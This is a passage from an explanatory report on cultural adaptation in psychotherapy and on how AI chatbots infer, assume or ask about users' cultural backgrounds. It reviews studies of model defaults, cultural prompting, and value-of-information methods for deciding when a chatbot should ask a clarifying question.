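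It is still a comparison between studies. Nobody randomly assigned research teams to adapt the explanation, and teams that did may also have trained their therapists better or known the community longer. Other meta-analyses confirm the overall benefit but leave its cause less clear. Smith, Domenech-Rodriguez and Bernal combined 65 studies with 8,620 participants and found an advantage of 0.46. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, which covers self-help programmes with little professional support, reports larger effects where developers had adapted more elements, but it had too few studies to tell which elements mattered.

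Practical changes may matter as much as explanations. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reports a benefit of 0.72 standard deviations for adapted depression treatments in 16 trials. Most changes in the trials it reviewed were to the language, setting and choice of therapist, and few were to the content. In *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups*, nine trials that changed the timing or length of treatment had a large average effect of 1.13. Their results varied widely, and most of the trials in the review had also adapted the content, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to timing or length.

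The size of the benefit also depends heavily on what the adapted treatment is compared with. Hall and colleagues (2016) found that the odds of remission were 9.8 times as high with an adapted treatment as with no treatment, but only about 3.4 times as high as with another active treatment. If 30% of clients in each comparison group reached remission, the rate with an adapted treatment would be about 81% in the first case and 59% in the second.

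Wakif, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, combined 16 trials involving 4,787 participants and found significant benefits for anxiety and bodily symptoms, but not for depression or post-traumatic stress. Only four of the trials compared the adapted therapy with another active treatment. The others used waiting lists or usual care, so much of the benefit may come from CBT itself rather than the adaptation.

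### A trial with South Asian Canadians

In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Online Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, Naeem, Husain and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 people, including patients, relatives, professionals and community leaders, and used the results to adapt a CBT manual. They then randomly assigned 146 Canadians of South Asian origin to 8 to 12 online sessions of either the adapted or the standard version.

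Clients liked the adapted therapy better, averaging 140.8 on a satisfaction scale compared with 126.7 for standard CBT, and both clients and therapists rated the working alliance more highly. But there was no detectable difference in how much the two groups' symptoms improved. Both groups began at about 24 points on a combined scale of anxiety and depression, and 36 weeks later they averaged 15.5 with the adapted version and 16.0 with the standard one.

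A modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 points in favour of standard CBT to 2.8 points in favour of the adapted version. The upper end is about 0.4 standard deviations, more than the average advantage in the meta-analysis by Benish and colleagues. The higher satisfaction may be due to the therapists rather than the manual, because only three therapists treated each group and those who used the adapted manual had extra training in cultural sensitivity.

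*Therapeutic Alliance and Post-Intervention Outcomes in a Sample of South Asian Canadians* (Wakif, Arulventh and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that clients who rated the alliance more highly had larger reductions in depression and anxiety. Therapists' ratings were not significantly related to any outcome. Feeling understood may help clients recover faster, but recovering may also lead them to think better of their therapist. Either way, a therapist's impression that a session went well is a poor substitute for the client's.

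### Would asking improve on adapting?

Research on adaptation supports using explanatory models, but it does not test asking individuals for theirs. Researchers find out what members of a group tend to believe and write it into a manual for every client from that group. In the Canadian trial, almost half the participants were born in Canada and the rest came from at least six countries. They included Muslims, Sikhs, Hindus, Christians, Buddhists and atheists, and some of them probably found the adapted explanation as foreign as the standard one. Naeem and colleagues did not measure how far each person had adopted the wider society's habits and outlook, so they could not check whether the manual suited some clients better than others.

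A therapist who asked could give each client an explanation that fits. The benefit would depend on how often the group's typical explanation is wrong for the individual. Suppose it suits 70% of clients, and a fitting explanation improves outcomes by the 0.21 standard deviations that Benish and colleagues found. Asking would then help only the other 30%, and the average gain across all clients would be 0.3 × 0.21, or about 0.06 standard deviations. A trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect it. Researchers could instead ask everyone first and enroll only people whose explanation differs from the manual's. Half would receive the manual's explanation and half would receive one based on what they said. This trial would need only about 360 people in each group.

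## What do AI systems assume about a user's culture?

An AI system that does not ask about a user's culture can proceed in three ways. It can answer from its default outlook, the values and habits it acquired in training. It can infer a culture from cues such as a name, a language or a place. Or it can follow a label in its instructions, such as a developer's statement that the users are Chinese American. *Cultural prompting* takes this third approach by telling a language model which country or group to answer for.

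Suppose Teresa, the hospital cleaner, writes to a chatbot in Portuguese that she is exhausted and cannot sleep. The chatbot's default outlook might lead it to tell her to go to bed at the same time every night. It might assume from her language that she is Brazilian. If its instructions described her as a Portuguese Catholic, it might suggest talking to her priest. In each case, it would fail to consider her night shifts and her wish to keep her troubles from the local Portuguese community.

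### The default outlook

Researchers often study a model's default outlook by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people in many countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues did this with five of OpenAI's GPT models. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The models are now old, and according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the study used only ten questions.

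Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, looked at which units of measurement models use by default. When they asked newer models where a user came from without giving any information about the user, the models most often answered that they could not tell. Models that did name a country most often named the United States, and one version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, named it 94% of the time. Yet when the same models had to read a temperature or estimate a distance from a picture, they mostly used metric units rather than the units Americans use. For prices, Google's Gemini always used dollars. The defaults therefore do not match any single country. They may partly reflect how often terms appear in English text, since "USD" appeared about twice as often in a large collection of web text as all the other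 currencies in the study combined.

### Identifying the country without using it

Miao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models adapt their answers when given cultural cues. They used an AI model to write short conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture, then filled in details from one of ten countries. In one conversation, the user gives a name and a phone number and later asks what temperature a thermometer shows. The thermometer has both scales, so the model should answer in Fahrenheit for James from the United States and in Celsius for Antoine from France.

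The researchers describe the ideal answer with a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, background) × P

The last term is the probability that the user has a particular background, given the cues. The term before it is the probability of each answer for a user with that background. The sum runs over all possible backgrounds. If the cues make it 90% likely that the user is French and 10% likely that the user is American, the model should strongly favour Celsius. To do so, it has to infer the user's likely background from the cues and combine that with what it has learned about local conventions.

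With one cue to the user's cultural background, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two cues it was nearly always right. The share of answers in the right unit started at 30% to 60%, because a model can often guess a plausible unit from the picture, but it rose much more slowly, even though the researchers had told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When the researchers told them to work out the background first and then answer, the larger models closed most or all of the gap, but the smaller ones still lagged behind.

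Changing the language of the conversation did not solve the problem either. In a small follow-up, the researchers translated conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. A Qwen model could then easily identify the country, but without further cues it still gave 29% of its prices in dollars.

The study also tested expressions whose meaning varies between people, such as whether 6 PM is "afternoon" or "evening". These questions have no correct answer, so the researchers counted how often a model's answer differed between countries. They report that answers differed more often as they added cues. But their detailed results for Gemini on ten clock pictures suggest that the model reacted more to the presence of a cue than to the country it indicated. Adding one cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and a second cue moved the boundary between noon and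 afternoon for seven.

Miao and colleagues also suggest that a model's default sometimes leans towards the country where it was made. In one of their examples, "I am from China" changed only 1.5% of a Qwen model's answers, while "I am from the US" changed 3.8%. But with 132 conversations per country, only two and five answers changed, which is too few to show a national leaning.

Models can also give one cue too much weight. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a history of conversations with a bilingual user, followed by a question that mixed two languages. The models based the language of their reply mainly on that question. When users were native English speakers with limited Korean and the question had mostly Korean grammar, one model replied in a suitable form only 2.0% of the time. The researchers' rule for suitability is debatable,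 since about 29% of the replies that bilingual people chose did not meet it. Even so, a 2.0% success rate shows that the model made little use of what earlier messages had revealed about the user.

Models may also respond differently to different cues to the same identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements as signals of race and gender. As its title indicates, testing a model only with names may lead to a different conclusion from testing it with dialect.

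### Health advice for people who only hint

Unsuitable health advice is harder to notice than a wrong unit of measurement. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 fictional users, ten from each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). The researchers took values and health-related norms from published cultural profiles, then randomly chose which values each user held. These values determined which norms the user followed. For example, one Afghan norm is that a person may hesitate to ask questions, which the researchers connect with respect for authority and politeness. A user who holds both values follows the norm, a user who holds neither avoids it, and a user who holds only one is neutral.

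Each fictional user then had 18 conversations with an AI model, which revealed their habits without stating their background. For example, a user might greet the model formally or mention leaving a decision to an elder. The models being tested then answered 52 real questions from health forums for each user. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of how a reply should suit that user's norms and graded the replies.

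| Information given to the model | GPT-5.2: norms the user follows | GPT-5.2: norms the user avoids | Gemini 2.5 Pro: norms the user follows | Gemini 2.5 Pro: norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| The conversations, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
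| A direct statement of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

The percentages show how often replies suited the user. Both models did far better with people who avoid their culture's norms than with people who follow them. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% with the first group when it knew nothing about the user (top row), which suggests that most of its success came from giving everybody the same general advice rather than from what Varadarajan and colleagues call "stereotype resistance". That advice suits a Nepali user who has dropped Nepali customs. The 18 conversations added only 4.4 percentage points for users who avoid the norms and 3 for those who follow them. Across the models, replies became less suitable as users followed more norms, so the people furthest from the default got the least suitable advice.

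GPT-5.2 scored only 22.2% even when told the user's norms directly, so missed hints do not explain all of the low scores. The marking may also be partly responsible, since a checklist may penalise a good answer about a rash for not mentioning who makes decisions in the family. GPT-5.2's marks agreed with those of two human markers on only 64% and 62% of a sample of replies, although the two humans agreed with each other on only 74%. The difference between the two groups of users is therefore better established than the exact percentages.

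### The same complaint in English and in Chinese

Language can affect a model's judgement even when the message means the same thing. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who finds it hard to concentrate and has no energy. The models rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely they themselves would be to recommend a therapist. The researchers independently varied whether the text was in English or Chinese and whether the model was to answer like someone from the United States or from China. They collected 100 pairs of ratings for each combination and model in July 2025.

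GPT-4o rated the friend's depression at 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, a difference too small to matter in practice. Its likelihood of recommending a therapist differed more, at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. DeepSeek's differences were much larger. It rated depression at 62.9 on average in English and at exactly 40 every time in Chinese. Its recommendation ratings also depended on the country in the instructions. The published averages imply ratings of about 73 for English with an American label and 36 for Chinese with a Chinese label.

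The statistical tests show that these differences were not just random variation in the models' answers. They do not show how models respond to Chinese in general, because the researchers used only one translation of one short message, even though they repeated the same prompt 100 times. A different Chinese phrase for having no energy might sound more or less serious.

If the difference is real, it may mirror one found in people. Heller and colleagues found that Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read about them in English. A model that reproduces this pattern would score well on a test of similarity to human answers, but it could also discourage some Chinese speakers from getting help. There may be good reasons to recommend therapy less strongly to a particular person, such as the cost or a fear of what relatives will say, but the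 language of the message does not show whether any of them apply.

### What cultural prompting achieves

Cultural prompting specifies a culture, so the model does not have to assume one. In the study by Tao and colleagues, it brought the later GPT models' answers closer to local survey results for 71% to 81% of countries, but not for the rest. Better questionnaire answers may not lead to better conversation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that telling models to play a member of a culture improved their match with one widely used set of national value scores, but did not consistently improve their answers to open-ended questions.

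The wording of the label matters too. A developer can tell a model that the user lives in Egypt, tell it to answer as an Egyptian, or ask it to predict what Egyptians would say. These are different tasks, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) treats them as separate conditions, along with using the local language. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with her father wants a helper who understands her situation, but a model imitating an average Egyptian may not understand it.

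In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) worked with community partners to write messages in Chinese from fictional Chinese American family caregivers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 replied to 45 of these messages, with and without an instruction to "fully consider their Chinese cultural background" and use language and values that fit it. Thirty-six people, who had lived in the United States for an average of 21 years, rated the replies without knowing which ones were written with the instruction.

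| Rating | GPT-4o without the sentence | GPT-4o with it | DeepSeek-V3 without the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence (out of 7) | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| Cultural relevance (out of 5) | 2.96 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Empathy (out of 5) | 3.52 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.41 |

All three improvements for GPT-4o were statistically significant, but none of those for DeepSeek-V3 were. A one-point gain in cultural competence is large for a single sentence, but the researchers had selected messages with a strong cultural element. They left out, for example, a message from a caregiver who gets a headache whenever the hospital bills arrive. Like the bus driver in California, this caregiver has a practical problem, and a model told to consider Chinese culture might treat it as a cultural one. The researchers therefore tested the label only where it was most likely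 to help. The raters also judged replies to other people's messages, so their scores show whether a reply seemed right for a Chinese American caregiver in general.

In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) used AI to adapt two Swedish texts in advance, one on facing feared situations and one on noticing automatic thoughts. The AI system and a Syrian-born psychologist each translated both texts into Arabic and adapted them, which took the psychologist four and a half hours. Then 128 Arabic speakers each rated two of the four resulting texts without knowing who had produced them. The raters were immigrants, refugees or their children, and most lived in Sweden, Denmark or Germany.

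In the first round of ratings, the AI versions averaged about 18.5 out of 25 for cultural relevance and the psychologist's versions 16.4, a significant difference. In the second round, the averages were 18.2 and 17.9, which did not differ significantly. Acceptability ratings did not differ significantly in either round. The experiment gives some reason to think AI can produce a first draft about as good as one psychologist's, which would make it cheaper to adapt treatments for a group. It cannot show whether adapting the texts helped, because nobody rated a plain translation. The researchers also excluded 453 of the 581 people who completed the ratings, because they were outside the target group or had finished in under ten minutes. The participants were not patients choosing a treatment for themselves.

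### When a person's preference departs from the norm

A country label may help a model describe what people there usually do, but the user may want to do something else. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built scenarios around this conflict. In one, a guest at a dinner in India is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. Either choice can be reasonable, so the researchers looked for patterns in the choices instead of marking answers right or wrong.

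The models differed widely. With a prompt that contained only the scenario, GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference in 35.8% of cases, while a small model from the French company Mistral allowed it in 0.02%. These rates depend on the set-up. Meta's Llama allowed the preference in 33% of cases in this comparison, but in 74% to 78% in another that tested the effect of mentioning age and gender. Still, most models usually chose the norm. Even when both guest and host preferred to ignore it, a group of larger models allowed this only 26% of the time on average.

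How much freedom models gave people depended more on country than on age or gender. Models gave more freedom in Western and Latin American settings, and less in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama allowed personal preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Models also gave locals less freedom than they gave foreigners in the same country. A Bangladeshi woman who asks whether she may skip a family custom could therefore get a stricter answer than a Canadian visitor with the same question.

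Strict answers for some countries might be accurate if people there insist more on their norms. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such scenarios and what most people would consider appropriate. The country in the scenario affected people's answers too, so models are not wrong to take it into account. But people agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Those who know a place well may see exceptions to its customs that outsiders miss. Models were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Telling the model to assume a participant's country, age and gender did not reliably help. It brought two models' rates closer to people's choices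 but left the others about the same or slightly worse.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Much of this research treats a country as a culture, because international surveys publish their results by country and a test needs some way to decide which answers are suitable. Miao et al. and Borah et al. both acknowledge that countries contain many languages, religions and regions, but the simplification affects what their results can show about helping individuals.

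A model that has identified a user's country can usually infer which units of measurement they use. Nearly everyone in France, for example, uses Celsius. Even so, the researchers had to leave Britain out of the questions on distance and room size, because people there use both systems. Beliefs about illness vary far more within a country. Like a treatment manual written for a group, a model that always applied the typical local explanation would be wrong about everyone who explains their illness differently, even if it identified their country correctly.

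General ideas about national character do not make up for what a model doesn't know about a user's culture. In the study by Borah and colleagues, Americans said they would follow the personal preference 22.9% of the time and Brazilians 42.1%. A model that relied on a common scale of individualism, which scores the United States at 91 and Brazil at 38, would have predicted that Americans would do so more often. The participants were online volunteers, who may not represent their countries.

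A national label also favours some members of the nation over others. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* compares the values models express when playing a member of a culture with those of subgroups within it, and finds that the models resemble some subgroups more than others. The subgroups they resemble vary between cultures and sometimes between models. A developer who writes "answer as a Nigerian" therefore gets answers that reflect some Nigerians' values more than others', without knowing whose.

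The labels in the two therapy experiments were even broader. The people who rated the Arabic texts were born in 14 places, from Morocco to Iraq, and about a third were children of immigrants. Varadarajan and colleagues did more to avoid this problem by creating fictional users who vary in which norms they follow. But each norm still comes from a profile of a whole culture, so these users can only accept or reject the norms in that profile. None of them could have an idea from outside it, like that of the plumber's wife in Boston who thought two pipes ran from her chest.

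*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that models predict survey answers more accurately on most questions when the prompt describes a person's values instead of naming a country. This supports asking users about their values, but only indirectly, because predicting a population's survey answers differs from helping one person in it.

### Which models researchers have tested

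The studies mix recent models with older and smaller ones:

| Study | Models | What represents culture |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 | Country |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 90B, Qwen 3.5 | Norms from profiles of six cultures |
| Borah and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, and Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek models | Country |
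| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | Language and country |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | A Chinese background |
| Demetry and colleagues | Not named in the article | Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees |

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers larger recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. Companies have since released more capable models, and the figures here may not hold for them. Some of the failures will probably shrink, since larger models were already better at using the right unit when instructed to consider the user's background. Size made less difference on conflicts between norms and preferences, where larger versions allowed preferences more often in some model families and less often in others. Even a much better model could not tell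 that Teresa is worried about her manager from the fact that she writes in Portuguese.

Most of these tests also did not let models say that they needed more information. Miao and colleagues required a number and a unit even when the model was unsure, Borah and colleagues offered two options, and Jia and colleagues asked for a rating. A model that replied with a sensible question would have failed. Researchers could change this cheaply by running newer models on the conversations that Miao and colleagues released and letting the models ask the user one question before answering. Miao and colleagues estimate that running Gemini on all of the conversations cost less than $100.

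## When should an AI system ask, and what should it ask?

*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 young adults who spent two days designing a chatbot they would want to use for mental health support. They tried ChatGPT first and wanted it to ask more about them. The participants were aged 18 to 24, and all were Asian, Black, or Hispanic or Latino. The study took place in a large metropolitan area on the US West Coast in the summer of 2026.

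One Black participant described social anxiety that went back to being in the minority at school. ChatGPT told him to aim for connection rather than perfection and asked nothing about his circumstances. An international student from Asia wrote about burnout and her parents' sacrifices. She gave her age, gender and country of origin, but ChatGPT responded as if she were an immigrant building a new life and recommended self-care. Another student objected to the suggestion that she confide in a friend because it "assumes a culture where mental health is easy to talk about".

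The participants wanted what they called "intentional" questions. One suggested a page for background information, like the form a patient fills in before a first appointment. Her idea became a mock-up of a questionnaire that appears at the start and returns from time to time. It covers topics such as ethnicity, immigration history, household, values and subjects to handle with care. The same team's chatbot also asks whether it needs to know anything that would affect the user's situation.

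Thirteen people are too few to represent all young adults of colour, and the researchers had invited them to draw on their identity when writing to ChatGPT, which made the lack of a question about identity easy to notice. Nobody has tested the questionnaire. Jeon and colleagues also found that giving ChatGPT more information did not reliably improve its advice, as the student with burnout discovered. *The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a more varied group, drew on interviews with 21 people around the world who had used chatbots for mental health support. These users combined chatbots with other kinds of support, often because the chatbots' help had cultural limits.

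For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) held eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain, and found that culture was hard to separate from money, transport and family. For example, a chatbot might recommend an electric air filter to someone whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. No training set will cover every such circumstance, so they suggest that a chatbot might learn about the user through conversation, as psychotherapists do. They propose this tentatively at the end of the paper, and the workshops did not test it. One health professional in Córdoba gave a reason for restraint, saying that some patients want to know everything, while others say, "Doctor, don't tell me anything, just tell me what to do."

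### When a question is worth its cost

Every question takes some of the user's time and patience, and some users will leave instead of answering. A system should therefore ask only if it expects to gain more from the answer than the question costs. Decision theorists call the expected gain the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language models and write it as:

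value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

V is the expected value of the system's best possible reply, and the sum runs over all the answers the user might give. The system should ask if the result outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his 81-year-old father can no longer live alone, and asks what to do. He may see taking his father in as a duty and want help with it, or he may see it as one option among several and want to compare them. From his message, the chatbot estimates a 70% chance that he holds the first frame and a 30% chance that he holds the second. A reply that fits his frame is worth 10 points to him, and one that doesn't is worth 2. These numbers are invented, and any scale would work as long as the burden of asking is measured on it too.

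If the chatbot guesses the more likely frame, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks and always uses the answer, the value is 10, so asking is better than guessing if the burden of the question is less than 2.4 points. The gain comes from the three conversations in ten where the guess would be wrong, in which asking adds 8 points (0.3 × 8 = 2.4).

The limit depends on the uncertainty and the stakes. At odds of 95 to 5, it falls to 0.4, and almost any question is a nuisance. If a misfit would do serious harm, and so is worth −20 instead of 2, the limit at the original odds rises to 9. People seem to weigh similar things. *Act or Clarify* (2026) models their choice between acting and asking using expected regret, which is how much worse they expect to do than if they had known the answer. In the example, the expected regret of guessing is 2.4, the same as the original limit.

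A question is worth less if the chatbot often ignores the reply. If it uses the reply only half the time and otherwise falls back on its guess, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.6 = 8.8, and the limit falls from 2.4 to 1.2. If it never uses the reply, the limit is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an answer has no positive value as information if it changes neither the system's beliefs nor its actions. Current models have real trouble using what they are told about a user, as GPT-5.2 did when Varadarajan and colleagues gave it a user's norms directly.

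The reply may also be hard to interpret. If the chatbot follows the reply and it points to the right frame 85% of the time, the expected value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 2, which is again 8.8. If it points to the right frame only 70% of the time, it is no more reliable than the original guess, so asking adds nothing. A vague question can therefore waste the user's time even when the subject is very important.

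### Covering both frames, or waiting for a correction

Asking also has to work better than other ways of dealing with uncertainty. The chatbot could cover both frames in one reply, with a section on caring for a parent at home and another on the alternatives. It could also guess and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that earlier methods mostly neglected the possibility of correction because they assumed that a conversation ended with the system's answer.

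The table compares these strategies in the same example, under the assumption that asking a question subtracts 1 point and that reading and correcting a wrong reply subtracts 2. A reply that covers both frames is worth 8 points to every user, since part of it is always irrelevant.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier frame | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 | 7.6 |
| Ask, and use the answer half the time | 8.8 − 1 | 7.8 |
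| Cover both frames | 8 for every user | 8.0 |
| Guess, and half of the misunderstood users correct it | 0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 | 8.5 |
| Ask, and always use the answer | 10 − 1 | 9.0 |
| Guess, and all of the misunderstood users correct it | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 | 9.4 |

Covering the possible cultural frames in one reply is better than asking the user which applies when the chatbot is poor at using answers. This works best with two or three frames that each take a few lines, since covering six makes the reply too long. It can also go wrong if one part offends the user. For example, a man who sees moving his father into a care home as abandoning him may stop reading when he reaches the section on care homes.

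The choice between asking and waiting for a correction depends on whether users speak up. Someone who gets a temperature in the wrong unit will usually say so. But Kleinman's patients often kept their explanations to themselves, and people who get advice that assumes the wrong values may likewise close the chat without objecting. A chatbot that relies on corrections will then do worst on the subjects where cultural frames matter most, and its developers will see few complaints.

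### Letting a model do the sum

Dong and colleagues turned the rule into a procedure that needs no extra training. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. It then drafts several questions, predicts the likely answers to each, and estimates how much each answer would improve its choice. If no question would help enough to justify asking it, the model acts without asking.

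The more common method, asking until the model reaches a set level of confidence such as 80%, ignores the stakes. In one test, a model had to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10. At 80% confidence, its expected loss is 0.2 points on the animal and 2 on the disease, so a question that deducts half a point could be worth asking only about the disease. Across games, diagnosis, flights and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best competing methods in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those methods for each task.

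Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar method on household tasks, with a language model playing the user. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. When the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often answered straight away. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt like this, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Giving a model more time to think therefore does not reliably make it ask when it needs to.

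None of these tasks was about culture, and applying the method to cultural frames raises a difficulty. To keep the calculation manageable, Dong and colleagues allowed only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. A model that works this way takes into account only the answers it has generated. An open question can bring out an idea nobody would have listed, such as the two pipes of the plumber's wife, so the calculation will tend to undervalue open questions. A developer could partly correct for this by reserving some probability, perhaps 10%, for "something else".

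### Training models to ask

Chatbots learn much of how they respond from people who compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. This probably discourages questions, because a full answer looks helpful immediately, while a question helps only a turn later, after the person has chosen. One remedy is to reward the model for how the whole conversation turns out.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. Zhang and colleagues simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question, then trained the model to prefer the clarifying question whose answers best revealed what each user meant. Others have rewarded models for a mixture of task success, efficiency and user engagement. Older research on *preference elicitation* treats a conversation as a series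 of decisions, in which each question takes some effort and its answer improves what the system does next. A question can then be worth asking because it makes a better second question possible, even if its own answer settles little.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Another model played the user. It knew the full description but had instructions to answer only what the trained model asked. At the end, the trained model wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model checked it for the missing details:

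reward = missing details recovered ÷ all missing details

The trained model had 32 conversations about each request, and training pushed it towards the ones with above-average rewards. If the average conversation recovered 40% of the details and one recovered 70%, the model became slightly more likely to repeat what it had done in that one. Details that are easy to guess turn up in most of the 32 conversations and make little difference to the comparison, so the reward favours asking good questions over guessing well.

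When the model could ask one question for each missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask anything, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking. Training also made each question roughly 22 to 37 words longer. When the trained model decided for itself when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Practice with simulated users who ran out of patience did not help it with other impatient users.

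The researchers then tested it in 456 sessions with 76 people, who looked at a picture, wrote a request for a copy and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, the copies were closer to the original, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions.

A cultural frame is harder to ask about than a picture, however. People in the study could look at the picture and say whether the car was red. Explanatory models are vague and changeable, so there may be no complete description for an AI system to recover. To use the same method, a developer would have to invent users with hidden frames and reward the system for advice that fits those frames. Language models would probably play these users, and Peters and colleagues note that training data is often about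 a group rather than from it. The system could therefore learn to ask about what outsiders believe a group cares about.

### Turning the interview into one or two questions

The CFI is a better starting point because its designers tested questions with patients to work out which subjects matter. Its 16 questions fall into four domains, and a chatbot could cover each domain with one or two questions in ordinary language.

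| Domain of the CFI | Questions for a conversation | When the answer would change the reply |
|---|---|---|
| What the problem is | "What's the hardest part of this for you?" "How would you explain it to someone close to you?" | The user has named a general problem, such as stress, that could mean many things |
| Causes, context and support | "What do you think is behind it?" "Is there anything about your family, work, money or beliefs that I should take into account?" | The usual advice assumes a cause, or resources, that the user may not have |
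| Coping and past help | "What have you already tried, and did any of it help?" | The obvious suggestion is one that most people will have tried |
| Help wanted now | "What would a good outcome look like for you?" "Is there anything you'd rather not do?" | There are several reasonable goals, or a common solution that some people reject |

A chatbot should rarely ask more than one or two of the table's questions in a conversation. If the user wants a recipe or the meaning of a word, it should ask none. In an emergency, it should give the urgent advice first, because a delay would do far more harm than advice that fits the user's cultural frame poorly. A user who has already said what matters should not have to repeat it.

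For most personal problems, the best first question is probably about the hardest part or the outcome the user wants. Either answer can rule out much of what the chatbot might say. Neither question requires the user to talk about ethnicity or religion, but both leave room for these if they matter. The workshop's questionnaire instead covers identity before the user has said what is wrong, an order that the CFI's designers rejected. Jeon and colleagues conclude that good personalisation may depend less on who the user is than on the circumstances behind the request. A young woman who says she cannot discuss depression with her parents has given the chatbot enough information to avoid suggesting a family meeting.

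The participants had a good reason to want a form, since they were tired of explaining themselves repeatedly. Stored answers would spare them this but also create privacy risks. A compromise is to save only what the user has found useful to mention, and to ask about anything else when it comes up.

Jeon and colleagues also recommend that a system first explain why it is asking. This explanation takes the place of the clinician's introduction to the CFI. A chatbot can give it in a clause, such as "so that I don't suggest things you've already ruled out". The explanation makes the question easier to answer or decline.

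Much of the clinical interview does not carry over to a chatbot. A patient has set aside 20 minutes for it, while a chatbot user may want a reply within seconds. The clinician has training, can hear a hesitation, and can return to a subject when the patient seems ready. Some participants in the workshop said that ChatGPT forgot things they had told it moments earlier. A clinician can also act on the answers, as Teresa's did. A chatbot can usually offer only words, and it may never hear from the user again. It should therefore not raise a painful subject, such as a death in the family, merely because the answer would be interesting.

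### One message, guessed at and asked about

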